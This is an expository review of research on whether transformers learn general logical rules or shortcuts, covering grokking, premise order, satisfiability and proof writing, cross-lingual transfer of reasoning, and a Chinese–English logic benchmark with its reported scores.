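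The networks were nearly perfect on problems like those in training. On the edited problems, where the best possible score was 1, RoBERTa-large scored 0.47 and T5, a family of Google models, scored 0.46 to 0.61 depending on size. Three computer science students averaged 0.88. Negation caused the most trouble. The networks came closer to the students when the researchers replaced a rule with its logically equivalent contrapositive, such as "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall". On those problems, T5-Large scored 0.77 and the students scored 0.81.

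Sanyal and colleagues argue that shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. They retrained RoBERTa on problems in which every set of facts and rules came with as many true statements as false ones, so that the number of rules, for example, did not help predict the answer. The score on edited problems rose to 0.83, still about 15 points below the score on familiar ones. But this balancing prevents only shortcuts based on the facts and rules, so the result excludes the ones that Zhang and colleagues measured but not all shortcuts. A network could still use features of the statement, such as whether it contains "not" or repeats a word from a particular rule.

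### Why one rule reached new facts and another did not

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, examined how a network combines memorised facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about invented entities. One task was composition, which chains two facts. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. There were 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. Training included every fact on its own, but only 95 per cent of the facts appeared in chains.

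After 14,000 training steps, the network was over 99 per cent accurate on the chains it had seen and no more than 9 per cent accurate on new ones. The researchers continued training for about fifty times as long, and its accuracy on new chains approached 100 per cent. Such improvement long after a network has fitted its training data is known as grokking. But it only occurred for facts that had appeared in other chains. The network had seen the remaining 5 per cent of facts only on their own, and its accuracy on chains of these facts was still zero after two million steps.

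In a second task, the network compared two entities, for example to determine which was younger. It grokked this task too, and here it also succeeded with facts it had seen only individually.

To explain the difference, the researchers traced how information moved through the layers. They took the activations (the numbers a network computes at each layer) from one problem, inserted them at a chosen point while the network worked on another, and checked whether the answer changed. In composition problems, the lower layers look up Barack's wife and the upper layers then look up Michelle's year of birth. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of that fact. They learn copies only of facts that some training example needed as a second step. In comparison problems, the lower layers look up both ages at once and the upper layers compare them, so one copy of each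 fact is enough.

The same analysis suggests why grokking happens. In one run, the training data contained 7.2 chains for each fact that appeared in chains, or about 274,000 chains. Memorising them all takes far more storage than keeping two copies of 40,000 facts, and the training method slightly penalises large weights, which favours the solution that needs less storage. Consistent with this explanation, the network grokked sooner when there were more chains per fact, while the size of the dataset did not have this effect.

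The network handled new chains almost perfectly, so it had learned to compose facts, but it could not compose facts stored only in its lower layers. What it learned was therefore more general than a shortcut but not a fully general rule. Wang and colleagues improved composition with facts that had appeared only individually in training by making layers share weights. Writing down "Michelle" should help for the same reason, because the next pass starts again from the lower layers, where her birth year is stored.

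Composition can also succeed partially. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), researchers trained transformers on chains of two operations on binary numbers and withheld certain pairs of operations. Accuracy was 88 to 94 per cent on the training chains and 28 to 73 per cent across four withheld pairs. The hardest of the four began with an operation that discards the last digit. According to the paper, discarding that digit let the network fit the training chains with an approximation.

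### Premise order and the subtraction shortcut

The order of an argument's premises can affect what a network learns, even though it doesn't affect the argument's validity. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a twelve-layer network to answer arithmetic problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, what is c?" without writing out the intermediate steps. They used remainders after division by 23 to keep the numbers small.

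When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the network scored 100 per cent on problems with up to five steps, the longest in training. It scored 99 per cent at six steps and nearly 90 per cent at seven. By swapping activations, the researchers found that it computed each intermediate result and passed it to the next step. When they shuffled the equations in training, accuracy at five steps was only about 40 per cent, even on test problems with the equations in the order of calculation.

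The network trained on shuffled equations apparently added up the numbers, keeping the sign in front of each one. For the problem above, this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct. If the second equation is b = 10 − a, the same method gives 6 + 2 + 10 + 4 = 22, but the right answer is 6. On five-step problems in the original order, the network scored 92 per cent when no equation subtracted a variable, 20 per cent when one did, and 4 per cent when two did. About a quarter of the steps in the training data subtracted a variable, so the network had plenty of examples to learn from.

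Lin and colleagues regard even the successful network as using a shortcut, because the variable it needed had always just been calculated, so it never had to search for it. That seems too harsh, since the network did calculate in steps and extended this to longer problems, though only when the equations were in a convenient order.

Four large models from 2024 had a similar weakness when they had to answer without showing any working. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 30 per cent as more of the equations involved subtracting a variable. It did better on nine-step problems with no such equations than on three-step problems with two.

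### Written steps in satisfiability problems

A set of statements is satisfiable if all of them can be true together. An argument is valid exactly when its premises and the denial of its conclusion are not satisfiable. Affirming the consequent is invalid, for example, because "if it rained, the ground is wet", "the ground is wet" and "it did not rain" can all be true if a garden hose wet the ground. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard form of the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a set of statements is satisfiable. In this form, every statement offers three alternatives, such as "P or Q or not R".

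A common way to solve this kind of problem is to assume that one letter is true or false, work out the consequences, and go back to try the opposite if they conflict. Pan and colleagues proved that for any chosen maximum number of letters, there is a seven-layer transformer that can do this by writing out its steps. They built one for up to 20 letters, and it solved every test problem. Their worst-case bound for 20 letters is about 42 million steps, but no test problem needed more than about 500.

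They then trained ordinary transformers on 500,000 problems with the steps written out. One recipe for generating the problems produced pairs that differed in a single symbol, where one was satisfiable and the other was not. A second chose the symbols at random, and a third favoured some letters over others. Networks trained on problems from any one recipe gave the right verdict more than 99 per cent of the time on problems from all three, as long as the number of letters was within the range used in training. BERT had failed to achieve this kind of transfer. But the written steps were all correct in only 86 to 99 per cent of cases, so some right verdicts came with faulty steps.

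Accuracy fell drastically on problems with more letters than in training. The researchers renamed the letters at random so that all 20 appeared in training, so unfamiliar names don't explain the fall. Some of it may come from networks that never gave an answer, which counted as errors. Pan and colleagues point out that their hand-built transformer also has a maximum problem size. But they chose that limit, whereas the trained networks began to fail just beyond the sizes they were trained on, as we would expect from a procedure fitted to those sizes.

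### Training models to write proofs

A model can guess whether a statement is true or false, but it is very unlikely to guess a whole proof. In *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two of Meta's Llama models to write proofs and checked every line with a program. The proofs use a logic whose only connective is "if … then", with two axioms and modus ponens as the only rule of inference. Even simple arguments need long proofs in this logic. For example, it takes seven lines to get from "if a storm came in, it rained" and "if it rained, the ground is wet" to "if a storm came in, the ground is wet".

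The researchers generated 9,000 proofs by starting from random conclusions and working backwards. They also replaced letters with random formulas, which changes a proof's appearance but not its structure. The larger model, with 8 billion weights, wrote correct proofs for 98 per cent of problems at depth 7, compared with 70 per cent for GPT-4o, which was given only a few examples in its prompt. Training included problems at that depth, so the 98 per cent does not measure transfer to harder problems. Accuracy fell as proofs became more complex, though the larger model did better on deeper proofs than one with 1 billion weights. Replacing letters with formulas helped, especially the smaller model.

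Every goal in this experiment had a proof, so the models never had to recognise that a conclusion does not follow. The experiment is good evidence that they can apply modus ponens, but it doesn't show whether they would reject affirming the consequent.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Written steps seem to matter most. Pan and colleagues attribute their networks' success on new recipes to these steps, in contrast with SimpleLogic, where BERT had to answer in one pass. But the problems and the networks also differed, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of written steps. All three satisfiability recipes also kept the ratio of statements to letters close to the value at which satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems are about equally common, which removed one obvious shortcut. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) provides a closer comparison because the same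 small networks learned the same tasks with and without written steps. The steps almost always improved performance on problems unlike those in training.

Researchers have also improved models that don't write out their reasoning steps. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports better results on unfamiliar problems after removing some biases that encourage shortcuts. One change let the network read the problem in both directions, as BERT does.

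Variety in the training data helps if it breaks the link between a shortcut and the right answer. Adding three-step problems made RuleTaker much better at five steps, and balancing the number of rules made BERT somewhat better on the other recipe. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) goes further in removing shortcuts. Its generator creates problems with unprovable conclusions by starting from a provable one and corrupting one randomly chosen premise in the proof. It also invents new names for every problem and shuffles the premises, so that neither vocabulary nor position reveals the answer. But shuffling the equations made Lin and colleagues' network worse, perhaps because the general method was then too hard to learn in one pass and a shortcut was the best it could do. Their results suggest that variety works best when the network is able to carry out the method that the varied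 problems require.

Problem length is the most persistent obstacle, but a "longer" problem can need more steps, contain more symbols, or have a more complicated structure. The transformer that Ran-Milo and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning took more steps than any training example required, on chains of the same total length. The satisfiability networks failed when the number of letters grew, which lengthens the text and adds possible cases. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, where the tasks included finding the deepest path in a branching structure, networks trained on a single size and structure did worst when the structure changed. We can therefore infer little about a network's rule from a failure on longer problems until we know which of these changed.

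### From small networks to large language models

The successes are easier to generalise from than the failures. If a network with 70 million weights can learn from examples to search for a satisfying case, a larger one presumably can too, given the same training. But Pan and colleagues trained their networks on half a million correct worked solutions in a fixed format, which is more regular than anything in ordinary text.

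The failures may come partly from the networks' small size or lack of other training. On Sanyal and colleagues' edited problems, a RoBERTa network that learned only from generated problems scored 0.14, compared with 0.47 for one that had first learned from ordinary text. Larger T5 models scored higher, rising from 0.46 to 0.61. Knowledge of ordinary English evidently also made the logic easier for RuleTaker to learn, since its accuracy fell from 99.3 to 83.3 per cent when the researchers replaced each word with an unrelated one throughout training and testing. This change left the logic intact but made the sentences ungrammatical.

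Size alone did not remove the shortcuts, however, since GPT-4o had the same trouble with subtraction as a small network. Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro a comparison task that required a search through thousands of facts. Guessing would score 33 per cent, and neither model scored above 38, with or without written reasoning. A small grokked transformer scored 99, but it had been trained entirely on those facts, whereas the large models were first given them in a prompt. All of these large models date from 2023 or 2024. Current ones have had much more training in writing out their reasoning, which makes them more like the satisfiability networks than like BERT. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks on which Altabaa and colleagues' small networks failed.

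None of these experiments shows whether the rule a network learns depends on the language of its training problems. The problems were written in either formal symbols or English sentences from a few templates, and many could be solved with a rule for sentences of the form "If X, Y". When Clark and colleagues asked people to rewrite their problems in more natural English, the best RuleTaker model scored 66.6 per cent overall and only 25.4 per cent on problems that needed four steps. After training on other rewritten problems, a RuleTaker model scored 98.8 per cent overall. Rewording within English made a large difference, so a change of language might make a larger one. Researchers can test this with a multilingual version of RuleTaker by training a model in one language and testing it in another.

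## Reasoning taught in one language and tested in another

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on logic problems in English, then test it on similar problems in Chinese. If the model has learned to work from logical form, it should do about as well in Chinese as in English, a kind of success called cross-lingual transfer. But if it has learned only how English sentences with "if" and "so" tend to continue, the training will not help it with their Chinese equivalents, 如果 and 所以.

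Successful transfer to another language shows that a model isn't relying only on patterns tied to English words, but it could still be using other shortcuts. The BERT networks that Zhang and colleagues trained based their answers partly on the number of rules in a problem. Translation doesn't change that number, so a network that only counted rules would do equally well in both languages.

Failure in Chinese is also ambiguous, because a model may have learned the rule but read Chinese badly. These experiments start with models pretrained on text in many languages, because a model that had never seen Chinese could not transfer anything to it. That text may already have taught the model some reasoning in Chinese, so researchers also need to know how well it reasoned in Chinese before the English training.

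### RuleTaker in nine languages

Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Language Barrier*, used Google Translate to put RuleTaker's facts, rules and statements into eight more languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Farsi. They fine-tuned mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, on problems in one language and tested it in the others.

Other tests mixed languages within a problem, which linguists call code-switching. The facts and rules were in English, and the statement to judge was in another language. For example, a network trained on English with French statements was then tested on English with Chinese or Arabic statements. Guessing would score 50 per cent on all of these tests.

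| Most steps needed | One language: same as training | One language: new | Mixed: same pair as training | Mixed: new statement language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 87.7% | 97.5% | 55.2% |
| 1 | 91.4% | 74.5% | 88.2% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 86.9% | 69.1% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 84.8% | 67.1% | 73.3% | 53.7% |

When the whole problem was in one language, much of the skill transferred. When the language changed, the network kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing on zero-step problems and about half on problems of up to three steps. The larger loss on problems with more steps could mean that the rule it learned was not fully independent of language, or that it misread some sentences, since longer proofs depend on more sentences.

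Almost nothing transferred on mixed problems, even those requiring zero steps of inference. In a zero-step problem the network only has to check whether the text already contains the statement, so it must have failed to match an English sentence with its equivalent in the new language. RuleTaker reuses a small vocabulary, so a network trained on English and French could learn which French word goes with which English one without learning a general way to match sentences across languages.

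Foroutan and colleagues blamed pre-training, in which mBERT had mostly seen one language at a time. They tried to fix this by changing the network's attention, which determines how much the network uses each word when processing another. Attention compares a "query" computed from one word with a "key" computed from another, and more information passes when the two match well. They added a second set of query weights, intended mainly for pairs of words in different languages. They trained only these weights, on English sentences followed by their translations, and then fine-tuned the network on logic problems.

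Adding new weights that had learned from translations, not logic problems, raised accuracy in new languages by up to 14 points on RuleTaker. When the training language was French and the problems had no reasoning steps, accuracy rose from 65 to 78 per cent on English problems with statements in new languages, and from 61 to 68 per cent when only the statement was in English. Giving the original network more mixed-language text instead raised the first score from 65 to 75 per cent but lowered the second from 61 to 55. Because the new weights helped without having learned from logic problems, the results suggest that much of the difficulty lay in connecting words across languages.

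These are small models from 2018 and 2019, and transfer between languages was uneven. Training with French helped most with Spanish and Italian, while Farsi and Arabic were nearly always the hardest.

### A shortcut that looked like transfer

Foroutan and colleagues also used LeapOfThought, whose problems combine stated facts with general knowledge. One problem might include the fact that birds have feathers and the question of whether a sparrow has them, but not the fact that sparrows are birds. Here the network did better on mixed problems than on problems entirely in a new language (72.9 against 65.1 per cent), probably because English facts helped it retrieve what it had learned from English text. The change to attention improved results by up to 4 points.

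The researchers had first tried a version in which the text supplied every necessary fact. Accuracy was surprisingly high even when the statement was in Farsi or Arabic. Suspecting a shortcut, they trained a model that saw the facts and rules but never the statement. It was right about 94 per cent of the time, so the model could usually infer the answer from the facts and rules alone. This shortcut still worked when the statement was translated, because the rest of the problem stayed in English.

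To remove the shortcut, they negated half of the statements at random and reversed the answers. But a model still scored 83 per cent after they replaced each statement's subject with an unrelated one, which should have made the problem unanswerable. They therefore reported only the results for problems with a missing fact, where the same replacement reduced accuracy to 51 per cent. Without these checks, the high scores in Farsi and Arabic would have looked like evidence of reasoning.

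### Separating reasoning from knowledge

A model may recall a fact in English but not in Hebrew, so a test that requires the fact will make its reasoning look worse in Hebrew. In *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore separated knowledge retrieval (recalling facts from pre-training) from what they call knowledge-free reasoning (drawing conclusions from information in the prompt). They fine-tuned four chat models with about 7 billion weights each, usually in English, and tested them in nine other languages.

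One set of questions included whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The researchers either supplied the relevant facts, such as how many children each man had, or left the model to recall them. Transfer between languages was much better with the facts supplied, in every language and for every model. For LLaMA-2, the model they studied most closely, transfer got worse as they supplied fewer facts.

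They measured transfer by taking the problems a model solved in the training language and finding the share it also solved in the new one, then correcting for guessing:

transfer ratio = (share also solved − chance) / (1 − chance).

If a model solves 400 four-option problems in English and 370 of those in Chinese, the share is 0.925. Subtracting the 0.25 expected from guessing from both this share and a perfect score of 1 gives a ratio of 0.675/0.75, or 90 per cent. The ratio leaves out problems the model got wrong in English, so it doesn't show whether the model makes the same mistakes in both languages.

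To test reasoning alone, Hu and colleagues generated multiple-choice problems in arithmetic, rearranging lists of words, and logic. The logic problems used invented names, as in "Alex is Aurora Vale. Everything that is Aurora Vale is Omicron Delta", from which it follows that Alex is Omicron Delta. They avoided existing problems partly because translating a problem can make it depend on extra knowledge. In one English problem about tree frogs, poison frogs and wood frogs, the task is to find the total number of frogs. The French word for tree frogs is *rainettes*, so a French reader has to know that *rainettes* are frogs.

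On the generated problems, the transfer ratio often exceeded 90 per cent in seven of the nine languages and sometimes approached 100. The models had done poorly before the training, so most of their success came from it. The exceptions depended on the model:

| Model | Languages with much weaker transfer | Presence in the pre-training text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | Arabic, Hebrew | Below 0.005% each |
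| BLOOMZ | German, Hebrew | Not among the languages its developers listed |

BLOOMZ had trouble with German, but LLaMA-2, which was trained on more German text, did not, so German itself is unlikely to be the cause. Hu and colleagues also tested versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral that other developers had trained further in Arabic or Hebrew. Transfer from English increased greatly, and in Hebrew the ratio exceeded 95 per cent. We would expect this if the original models had learned the skill but could not read the problems well enough to use it. Perhaps surprisingly, LLaMA-2 transferred the skill about as well after training in Arabic or Hebrew as after training in German or Chinese.

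Word matching may have contributed to these high ratios. In the published logic example, "Alex is Omicron Delta" is the only option in which both names come from the premises. In the word-list example, the right option is the only one whose words all come from the original list. A model could solve both examples by matching words, in any language. The researchers built some of the wrong options in the logic problems from names in the premises, so matching may not always have worked there. But every problem had a right option, so the model never had to decide that nothing followed. High transfer on these problems therefore doesn't show that a model would reject affirming the consequent in either language.

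### Overlapping neurons

Hu and colleagues then gave LLaMA-2 the same question in several languages and recorded its activations at the final question mark. They counted a neuron, one of the network's computing units, as active if its value was far enough from zero. For two languages, their measure of overlap is twice the number of neurons active in both, divided by the sum of the numbers active in each. If 100 neurons are active in English and 100 in Chinese, and 60 of them are the same, the overlap is 0.6. With more than two languages, a neuron must be active in all of them to count as shared.

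The neurons active in different languages overlapped more for reasoning problems than for factual questions, whatever cut-off the researchers used for "active". The difference was clearest in layers 6 to 25 of the model's 32. Fine-tuning on reasoning increased the overlap, but fine-tuning on factual questions did not. The researchers suggest that the model stores facts separately for each language but uses largely the same neurons to reason in all of them.

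The reasoning problems in this comparison came from a few templates and all ended by asking which option to choose, while the factual questions varied much more. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect a shared task format rather than shared reasoning. The researchers also did not identify particular neurons for reasoning, and they acknowledge that their support for the hypothesis comes from overall measurements. Showing that the shared neurons do the reasoning would require altering them and checking whether the answers change in every language.

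### Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning

The models that Hu and colleagues tested could only choose from set answers, such as "yes" or "no", or a letter from A to D. A model that writes a chain of thought, however, can write it in a different language from the question. This mattered in *Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of teaching a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Base, to solve maths problems. One was supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions in the training language, and the other was reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers.

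They tested the results on MGSM, a set of English school maths problems that people translated into ten other languages. The average below covers English and nine of those languages.

| Training | Average | English | German | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 63.4% | 33.5% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning in English | 45.2% | 64.7% | 50.7% | 26.2% |
| Fine-tuning in German | 46.3% | 63.9% | 57.5% | 28.8% |
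| Reinforcement learning in English | 62.7% | 85.8% | 70.8% | 47.5% |
| Reinforcement learning in German | 71.5% | 91.0% | 80.5% | 63.3% |

Reinforcement learning transferred much better than fine-tuning, and it worked better in German than in English, even on English problems. French and Japanese were nearly as good as German. The training language made little difference to fine-tuning. In a larger model, with 7 billion weights, reinforcement learning kept its advantage over fine-tuning, but German's lead over English shrank from 8.8 points to 2.

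On a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning in seven languages other than German, the model averaged 47.6 per cent after reinforcement learning on German maths and 25.9 per cent after fine-tuning on German maths. Before training, it scored 1.1 per cent in Filipino, far below chance, so it must usually have failed to give a usable answer. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from learning to state an answer in the required form rather than from better logic.

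Huang and colleagues offer three explanations for these differences, which they describe as preliminary.

After reinforcement learning in German, the model switched largely to English when solving German problems on a harder maths test, and none of its solutions were mainly in German. After reinforcement learning in English, it still answered German problems in German 96 per cent of the time. The German-trained model scored 60.7 per cent on the German problems, compared with 50.9 per cent for the English-trained model, but they scored almost the same on the English problems, at 62.8 and 62.7 per cent respectively.

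The researchers then made half of the reward depend on using the question's language. The German-trained model's average fell from 61.4 to 52.0 per cent, and its score in Japanese fell from 60.1 to 41.6, but its score in English hardly changed. When they instead rewarded it for using a different language from the question's, its average was 60.0, so the drop was not simply due to correct answers counting for less of the reward. These results are good evidence that the model reasoned better in English, and that training in German had taught it to switch to English.

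The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on correct solutions from the version trained by reinforcement learning. The copy averaged 66.8 per cent on MGSM, compared with 46.3 for fine-tuning on the original German solutions and 71.5 for reinforcement learning itself. Most of the gap between the original fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore depends on which solutions the model imitates, rather than on imitation itself. But the better solutions were probably mostly in English, so this experiment does not separate the benefit of a model's own solutions from the benefit of English.

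Reinforcement learning in German moved the model's average final-layer activation 1.75 units from its starting point, compared with 2.26 units for reinforcement learning in English. The researchers suggest that smaller changes preserve reasoning structures from pre-training, but their own figures count against this. With the reward for matching the question's language, the German-trained model moved 1.91 units, still less than the English-trained one, but it was less accurate (52.0 against 55.7 per cent).

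If the switch to English explains most of the transfer, the result is weak evidence for universal rules. A model that translates every problem into English and reasons in English can do well in ten languages using patterns it learned from only one. Its success would still show that it can extract the content of a German problem, but its reasoning could depend on English as much as that of a model that reads only English.

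### Rewarding agreement between languages

A model that follows an invariant rule gives the same answer to the same problem in every language. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, turned this into a training method that does not use correct answers at all. They took 1,000 English maths questions and had the model translate them into other languages. The model then wrote 32 solutions in each language, and the reward for each solution was

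reward = log(share of all answers, across languages, that match this one).

If half of all answers are 42 and a tenth are 36, an answer of 42 scores log 0.5 = −0.69 and 36 scores log 0.1 = −2.30. The training therefore makes 42 more likely in every language, whether or not it is correct.

Average accuracy on MGSM nonetheless rose from 55.2 to 76.9 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its score rose from 44.0 to 88.4 in Russian, from 37.6 to 65.6 in Bengali and from 84.2 to 88.4 in English. Weaker languages did not always benefit, and a 7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse in Swahili. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on only Bengali and French, its accuracy in the other languages rose by an average of 18.2 points.

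These gains do not seem to depend on switching to English. Elhady and colleagues' model reasoned in the language of the question. They compared their method with fine-tuning on long English solutions, which led the model to reason in English and then answer in the question's language. With the largest model, that approach averaged 75.6 per cent, almost as high as theirs, but needed about three times as much text. For school maths, at least, a model can evidently learn to reason in the question's language about as well as it would by reasoning in English first.

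The reward depends only on agreement between languages, so training could make a model consistent without teaching it a rule. A model that answered 0 to every question in every language would earn the highest possible reward, log 1 = 0. The rise in accuracy shows that this did not happen. The 14-billion-weight model also improved by 3.4 to 6.2 points on three other sets of maths and science questions, so it had learned something that extended beyond the training problems. Before training, the smallest model averaged 37.7 per cent by majority vote over 32 attempts in each language. After training, it averaged 40.9 per cent with a single attempt, so training did more than make it settle on the answer it already gave most often in each language.

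Rewarding agreement probably works in maths because wrong answers tend to differ. If 40 per cent of the solutions are correct and the rest contain various slips, the correct number can still easily be the most common answer. A question about validity has only two answers, so all wrong answers are the same. Suppose a model judges the invalid argument from wet ground to rain in several languages, and 60 per cent of its verdicts are "valid". If the reward is the log of each verdict's share, the wrong verdict gets log 0.6 = −0.51 and the right one gets log 0.4 = −0.92. Training would push the model towards affirming the consequent in every language while improving its cross-lingual consistency.

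Such a majority is quite plausible for conditionals. Eight of the models that Morosi and colleagues tested treated every "if" as "if and only if" in all four languages, and rewarding agreement would only have strengthened that reading. Elhady and colleagues evaluated their method mainly on maths, so their results don't show how it would affect logical reasoning. The effect would depend on how often a model already gives the same wrong verdict in different languages.

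## The same argument put in different languages

Researchers can take arguments whose validity they know, write each one in several languages, and measure how often a model gives the same verdict in all of them. They don't need to train the model to do this. If the verdicts differ, the model may be relying on patterns tied to one language, or it may have misread a sentence.

### One hundred patterns in English and Chinese

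Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ChLogic*, began with 100 patterns in logical notation, so they knew the right answers before any sentences were written. The 60 "general" patterns include modus ponens, affirming the consequent, and equivalences such as the one between "not both P and Q" and "not P or not Q". The 40 "difficult" patterns resemble textbook exercises and often involve the order of "every" and "some". For example, if there is someone whom everybody admires, then everybody admires someone, but the reverse doesn't follow.

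They applied each pattern to 50 situations, which gave 3,000 general and 2,000 difficult problems. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote each problem in English and in five kinds of Chinese. Another model checked the wording, and people reviewed the results. One problem affirms the consequent about an exam. In loose English translation, four of its Chinese versions run:

| Kind of Chinese | The argument |
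|---|---|
| Standard | If Li Ming read the question carefully, he passed. He passed. So he read it carefully. |
| Colloquial | If Li Ming read it properly, he'd get through. He got through. That shows he read it. |
| Rhetorical question | Li Ming passed. Doesn't that show he read the question carefully? |
| Perturbed | Given that careful reading would get him through, and that he passed, can't we conclude that he read carefully? |

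The fifth kind, natural written Chinese, is close to the standard version but more fluent.

The rhetorical version omits the conditional. This doesn't change the right answer here, because the conclusion doesn't follow either way. In a modus ponens problem, the omission would change the answer, since "Li Ming read the question carefully" does not by itself imply that he passed. The researchers' instructions prohibited omitting a premise the answer depends on, but if other rhetorical versions have the same defect, some low scores on them reflect missing premises.

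Zhou and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, two sizes of Ministral, and GLM-5.1. Qwen3 and GLM-5.1 come from Chinese companies and Ministral from a French one. All are open models, so the results may not apply to closed frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Two conditionals that differ by two characters

Chinese has two conditional constructions that look very similar. 只要 P 就 Q (*zhǐyào … jiù*) means that P is sufficient for Q, while 只有 P 才 Q (*zhǐyǒu … cái*) means that P is necessary for Q. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rule about exams:

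| Premises | Logical form | Did Xiao Wang register? |
|---|---|---|
| 只要报名成功，就能参加考试。小王参加了考试。(As long as you register, you can take the exam. Xiao Wang took it.) | If P then Q; Q | Not necessarily |
| 只有报名成功，才能参加考试。小王参加了考试。(Only if you register can you take the exam. Xiao Wang took it.) | If Q then P; Q | Yes |

Concluding that Xiao Wang registered is affirming the consequent when reasoning from the 只要 rule, but modus ponens when reasoning from the 只有 rule.

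A model that answers "yes" to the 只要 problem may have committed the fallacy, or it may have misread 只要 as 只有 and reasoned validly. Asking whether Xiao Li can take the exam if she has registered could help distinguish the two. A model that misread 只要 as 只有 should answer "not necessarily", because under that reading registration is required but may not be enough. A model that read 只要 correctly should answer "yes", even if it committed the fallacy about Xiao Wang. But a model that took 只要 to mean "if and only if" would also answer "yes" to both questions, so the second question would not distinguish this reading from the fallacy. Morosi and colleagues found this reading, called conditional perfection, in eight models in four European languages.

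Zhou and colleagues wrote 100 problems of this kind in Chinese, including some with words for "unless" and "otherwise". The five larger models scored between 60 and 78 per cent. Translating the problems into English with DeepSeek-V3 did not reliably remove the difficulty. The scores again ranged from 60 to 78 per cent, but GLM-5.1 rose from 60 to 78 and Qwen3-8B fell from 78 to 62.

### Scores against a model that always says yes

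The right answer is "yes" for 78.3 per cent of the general problems and 55 per cent of the difficult ones, so a model that always answered "yes" would get those scores, known as the majority-label baselines. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did this on the general problems and scored 78.3 per cent in English and in every kind of Chinese. Judged by consistency alone, it would seem to apply the same logical rule in both languages.

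| Problems | Model | English | Standard Chinese | Rhetorical Chinese | Standard Chinese translated back into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (baseline 78.3%) | Qwen3-8B | 98.40% | 90.53% | 68.69% | 99.10% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 99.07% | 95.73% | 93.53% | 99.30% |
| | Ministral-8B | 92.03% | 79.83% | 70.57% | 91.20% |
| | GLM-5.1 | 98.30% | 92.60% | 78.89% | 97.73% |
| Difficult (baseline 55%) | Qwen3-8B | 80.50% | 52.50% | 34.00% | 74.60% |
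| | Qwen3-32B | 96.05% | 83.10% | 69.35% | 79.00% |
| | Ministral-8B | 68.55% | 64.55% | 49.25% | 67.65% |
| | GLM-5.1 | 84.70% | 81.00% | 52.30% | 62.95% |

Qwen3-8B averaged 79.6 per cent on general problems across the five kinds of Chinese, barely better than the baseline of always answering "yes". On rhetorical questions, both it and Ministral-8B scored below that baseline. The larger Qwen3-32B averaged 95.1 per cent on the same measure, closing most of the gap on general problems, but on difficult problems it still scored almost 27 points lower in rhetorical Chinese than in English.

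A model that scores below the baseline may still be able to distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. Ministral-3B scored only 59.3 per cent on the general problems in English, but it was right on 52.8 per cent of the problems whose answer was "yes" and 82.6 per cent of those whose answer was "no", an average of 67.7. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 50, with 100 per cent on the "yes" problems and 0 on the "no" problems. In rhetorical Chinese, Ministral-3B rejected every fallacy but accepted only 13 per cent of the valid arguments. Zhou and colleagues published separate figures for "yes" and "no" problems only for the two smallest models.

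The prompt may also have lowered the models' scores. It required a one-word answer, "yes", "no" or "unknown", although "unknown" was never correct on the general or difficult problems. It defined "no" to include invalid inferences and "unknown" to mean that the facts don't settle the conclusion. Both definitions fit affirming the consequent, since the facts don't settle whether Li Ming read the question. A model that answered "unknown" was therefore right that the conclusion didn't follow, but got no credit. Such answers might help explain why Qwen3-8B scored only 34 per cent on rhetorical versions of the difficult problems, where guessing at random between "yes" and "no" would have scored about 50.

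### Evidence that the models misread the Chinese

Zhou and colleagues suggest that many errors occur before any inference, when a model works out the logical form of a Chinese sentence. Their main evidence is that after DeepSeek-V3 translated the standard Chinese versions back into English, all five of the larger models scored about as well on the general problems as they had on the original English.

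The pattern of errors supports this explanation too. Equivalences make up only 15 per cent of the general problems, but they account for more than half of each of the five models' drop in accuracy from English to standard Chinese. One equivalence is that the grouping in "P and Q and R" makes no difference. Qwen3-8B got 90 per cent of the problems testing it right in English and none in standard Chinese. Ordinary sentences have no brackets, so the wording has to show the grouping, and the Chinese wording may have done this badly. By contrast, all five models got every modus ponens problem right in standard Chinese.

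Qwen3-14B answered every modus tollens problem ("if P then Q; not Q; so not P") correctly in English and standard Chinese, but only 20 per cent in colloquial Chinese and 4 per cent in rhetorical Chinese. The model could evidently apply the pattern to Chinese sentences, but it may have failed to track the negations, because modus tollens has a negative conclusion and a rhetorical question can reverse a sentence's apparent meaning.

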